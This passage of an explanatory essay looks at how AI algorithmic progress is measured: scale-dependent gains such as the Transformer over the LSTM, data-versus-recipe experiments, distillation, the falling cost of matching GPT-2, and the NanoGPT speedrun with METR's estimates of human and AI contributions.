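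The researchers tested how much the slopes matter by changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860× when they kept the losses measured at 10^16 operations fixed, and from 17× to 2.16 million× when they let those losses change too. The first range is more useful because the second includes results from curves that contradict the measurements. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain.

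The LSTM might also have been a poor representative of LSTMs in general, because the researchers used a plain one-layer version and left out variants developed after 2018. They did look for better settings, though. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. A two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version at every size.

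There is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute in small models. The evidence for the extrapolated total is much weaker, and even the first digit of that total is probably unreliable.

### The date of an invention and the years in which it pays off

A scale-dependent innovation has a date of invention and then a period in which growing compute makes it more valuable. The correction to Kaplan's rule is the clearest case, because the paper gives a formula for its gain at any amount of compute. The formula produces these values:

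| Training compute (operations) | Gain from the 2022 rule |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.1× |
| 10^20 | 1.2× |
| 10^21 | 1.8× |
| 10^22 | 3.4× |
| 10^23 | 7.3× |
| 10^24 | 18× |

A developer using 10^20 operations would hardly have noticed the mistake, but one using 10^24 would have wasted most of the compute. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suggests that the correction took until 2022 partly because the mistake mattered little before training runs became huge. Finding it also required many expensive runs.

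Growing compute can therefore affect when researchers make a discovery as well as how much it improves performance. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by an obvious margin at current scales. In 2017 researchers had to notice a much smaller advantage.

Progress is harder to date from efficiency when an innovation's advantage grows with scale. Byrnes imagines that the field switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except the amount of compute. If the Transformer's advantage were ten times as large at 2025 scales as at 2018 scales, a study that compared models with LSTMs would find a further tenfold improvement in methods between those years, even though nobody had invented anything in that time.

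The measured gain depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains four Transformers with the same recipe, giving each one ten times as much compute as the last. Each has a mixture of experts, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. The first model is 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and the mixture of experts doubles efficiency compared with an ordinary Transformer at all four scales.

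| Model | Compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over an ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100× | 2× |
| 2 | 10 | 240× | 2× |
| 3 | 100 | 600× | 2× |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,450× | 2× |

If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, it grows tenfold about every 19 months. At that rate, methods seem to improve about 1.7× a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against the ordinary Transformer. Both calculations are correct, though only the comparison with the Transformer shows that the methods stayed the same.

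The doubling is an assumption. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from a mixture of experts also grew with compute, reaching 7× at 10^22 operations in one and 20× at 10^20 in the other. If these studies are right, the last column would rise too.

Someone whose compute never grows misses most of the gain from innovations. According to Forethought, the first version of the paper found that innovations up to 2025 gave a gain of 21,400× at the frontier of compute but only 155× at 10^18 operations. A record of an innovation should therefore give its date of invention, the baseline, and the gain at each amount of compute that someone has tested. For example, a record of the Transformer's 77× gain should state that it is relative to the LSTM at the 2017 scale of compute.

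### Why these experiments miss better data

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* trained all its models on the same collection of web text. This was necessary because loss depends on the text a model has to predict, so losses on different collections are not comparable. But it means the experiments can't detect gains from better data.

Loss may also be the wrong measure for finding gains from training data. Adding thousands of worked mathematics problems to the training data may raise a model's exam scores a lot without making it better at predicting ordinary web pages. The 6.5× gap left by the reconstruction is therefore not an upper limit on training data's contribution to benchmark scores.

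In *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge's main evidence for the importance of data is that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 despite having nearly the same design and training setup. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 learned from large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge presents this as a judgement from experience, without detailed measurements.

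As a test, Millidge also proposed training old and new recipes on both old and new data with the same compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a version that Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public recipe and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked by Reddit users, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb.

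They trained models with different combinations of the two changes, using up to 10^19 operations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Compounding their yearly figure over six years gives the total for both changes.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Newer recipe | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Newer data | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| Both together | 1.57× | about 15× |

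The gain from data was about three times the gain from the recipe. But the separate gains multiply to 44×, three times the gain from both together, so this experiment has the same problem as the earlier ablations. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. Even so, the savings in compute may not multiply, because the extra compute needed for the same rise in score can vary greatly with the starting score.

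The choice of benchmarks also affects how datasets rank. The Pile, a later and more varied collection, did much worse than OpenWebText. It includes patents, scientific papers and computer code, which probably help little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. Coding benchmarks could have produced a different ranking.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach doubts that better text deserves most of the credit. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model that matched the smallest GPT-2 model on one benchmark with roughly a tenth as much text. But GPT-2 was probably trained on the same pages many times, and OpenAI didn't yet know how much text suited a model of that size. Gundlach guesses that better text alone would have saved a factor of 2 to 4.

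Repetition is less likely to explain Patel and Han's result, because at 10^19 operations a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter reads about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has about 9 billion. A stronger objection is that their models were tiny. Careful filtering helps small models more because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until training on all the text worked best.

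The comparison also undervalues changes to a training recipe that save little compute in a small model but prevent a large training run from failing or let a large model fit into memory. Patel and Han think such changes were the main contribution of research on methods.

### Distillation and the falling cost of GPT-2

Patel and Han did not test synthetic data or distillation, the training of small models to imitate larger ones. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score falls about threefold each year. As the largest models improve, the small ones trained on their output improve too.

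Distillation probably doesn't fully explain rapid software progress. Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast rates. But models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods, which need growing compute to produce gains.

The cost of matching GPT-2 shows how little a total reveals about its causes. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while Karpathy's own program, nanochat, could beat its score for about $73 in January 2026. Byrnes suggested one way to divide this 600-fold saving:

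| Cause | Guessed saving |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning methods | 5× |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

These factors multiply to exactly 600, but so would many others, such as half the factor for data and twice the factor for methods. Someone would have to train models with the missing combinations to choose between them.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

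The NanoGPT speedrun avoids some of these problems by fixing the data, the target and the hardware. It is a public contest, founded by Keller Jordan, to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and text from the FineWeb dataset, and the model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on text held back from training. The main contest started from a GPT-2-sized model with 124 million parameters.

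Jordan's *modded-nanogpt* includes a history of records with the code for each one, so anyone can see what changed. It also includes a software package that keeps the versions of the main programs the same.

| Date | Training time |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes 10 seconds |
| October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 85.56 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77.34 seconds |

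The January 2025 time is calculated from the 57% reduction that METR gives for later records. The October time comes from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. According to Wang (2026), an AI system built by the company Recursive set the June record, improving on a time of 79.7 seconds.

As the table shows, contestants made training about 14 times as fast in eight months of 2024, mostly by catching up with published research rather than inventing new methods. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set by March 2026, with help from an AI model, and found that only one of the first 20 introduced an original idea, compared with 33% of the later records.

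| Where the idea came from | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|
| Copied directly from a paper or software library | 6.7× |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6× |

A record's date therefore shows when someone first made an idea work in this contest. That is the date of invention only if the idea was original, since a copied idea may have been published years earlier.

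Most of the gains also came from fairly simple changes. METR attributes about 21× of the 31× total to changes that needed no deep new idea. For example, switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool, made training 30% faster. The most influential original idea was Muon, an optimizer introduced in the third record. It was later used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

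Gundlach sorted the records by the part of the system they improved, also with AI help, and found that changes to the model's design produced the largest gains. Nearly all of the speed-up came from using fewer operations, and running them faster contributed only about 1.1×. The 1.1× figure may be too low, because Byrnes notes that upgrading one software library alone made training 9% faster. It would probably be higher for a project that, unlike this one, started with poorly optimized software.

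Gundlach estimates that, with the data held fixed, the operations needed fell by 1.6× a year from GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026. This rate implies a gain of 6.8× from 2019 to 2023, while the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* predicted only 2.9×. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks work only in that contest, but also that the experiments missed some real innovations.

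### What a 1% improvement costs

In July 2026, METR estimated how much human work went into each improvement. Two leading contestants said six of their records, which together cut training time by 9.8%, took them about 140 hours. An AI model estimated the hours for every record from its code and discussion. METR multiplied those estimates by 1.58 because the AI had underestimated the hours for the six records.

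For records since January 2025, each 1% improvement took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Earlier records had cost only about $200 per 1%, because other researchers had already developed most of the ideas. The $2,500 figure stayed surprisingly stable as training time fell from about three minutes to one and a half.

The estimate is rough. The interval for the correction factor alone runs from 1.07 to 2.62, and the total leaves out the work behind published papers and most informal discussion. It does include some failures, which matter because the contestants spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and the public record leaves those ideas out.

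METR also had AI agents try to improve the March 2026 record, spending up to $10,000 on each run. In repeated tests, Claude Opus 4.8's changes made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5's about 1%. Two older models also appeared to make progress, but their improvements disappeared when METR reran the final programs. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50–60% of the newer models' gains, partly because some changes were tuned too closely to the exact target.

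### From the speedrun to large models

The speedrun can show exactly when a method worked and how much time it saved, but only for one small model. Because the target never changes, the contest can't reveal an advantage that appears only with more compute. Jordan has said that some of the winning changes are unlikely to work in larger models. Prime Intellect, which tested 18 AI models on a similar speedrun, also thinks the methods might not be useful in real training.

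Tests on somewhat larger models are more encouraging. Gundlach found similar gains in models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though the gains were slightly greater in the smaller one. But the leading companies' models are far larger than either, and Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of new optimizers over AdamW shrank as models grew.

Muon's adoption in Kimi K2 shows that a speedrun idea can be useful at large scale, but not how much of Kimi K2's performance came from it. To estimate that, researchers would have to train models of several larger sizes with and without Muon, tune both versions equally well, and measure how the gain changes with model size.
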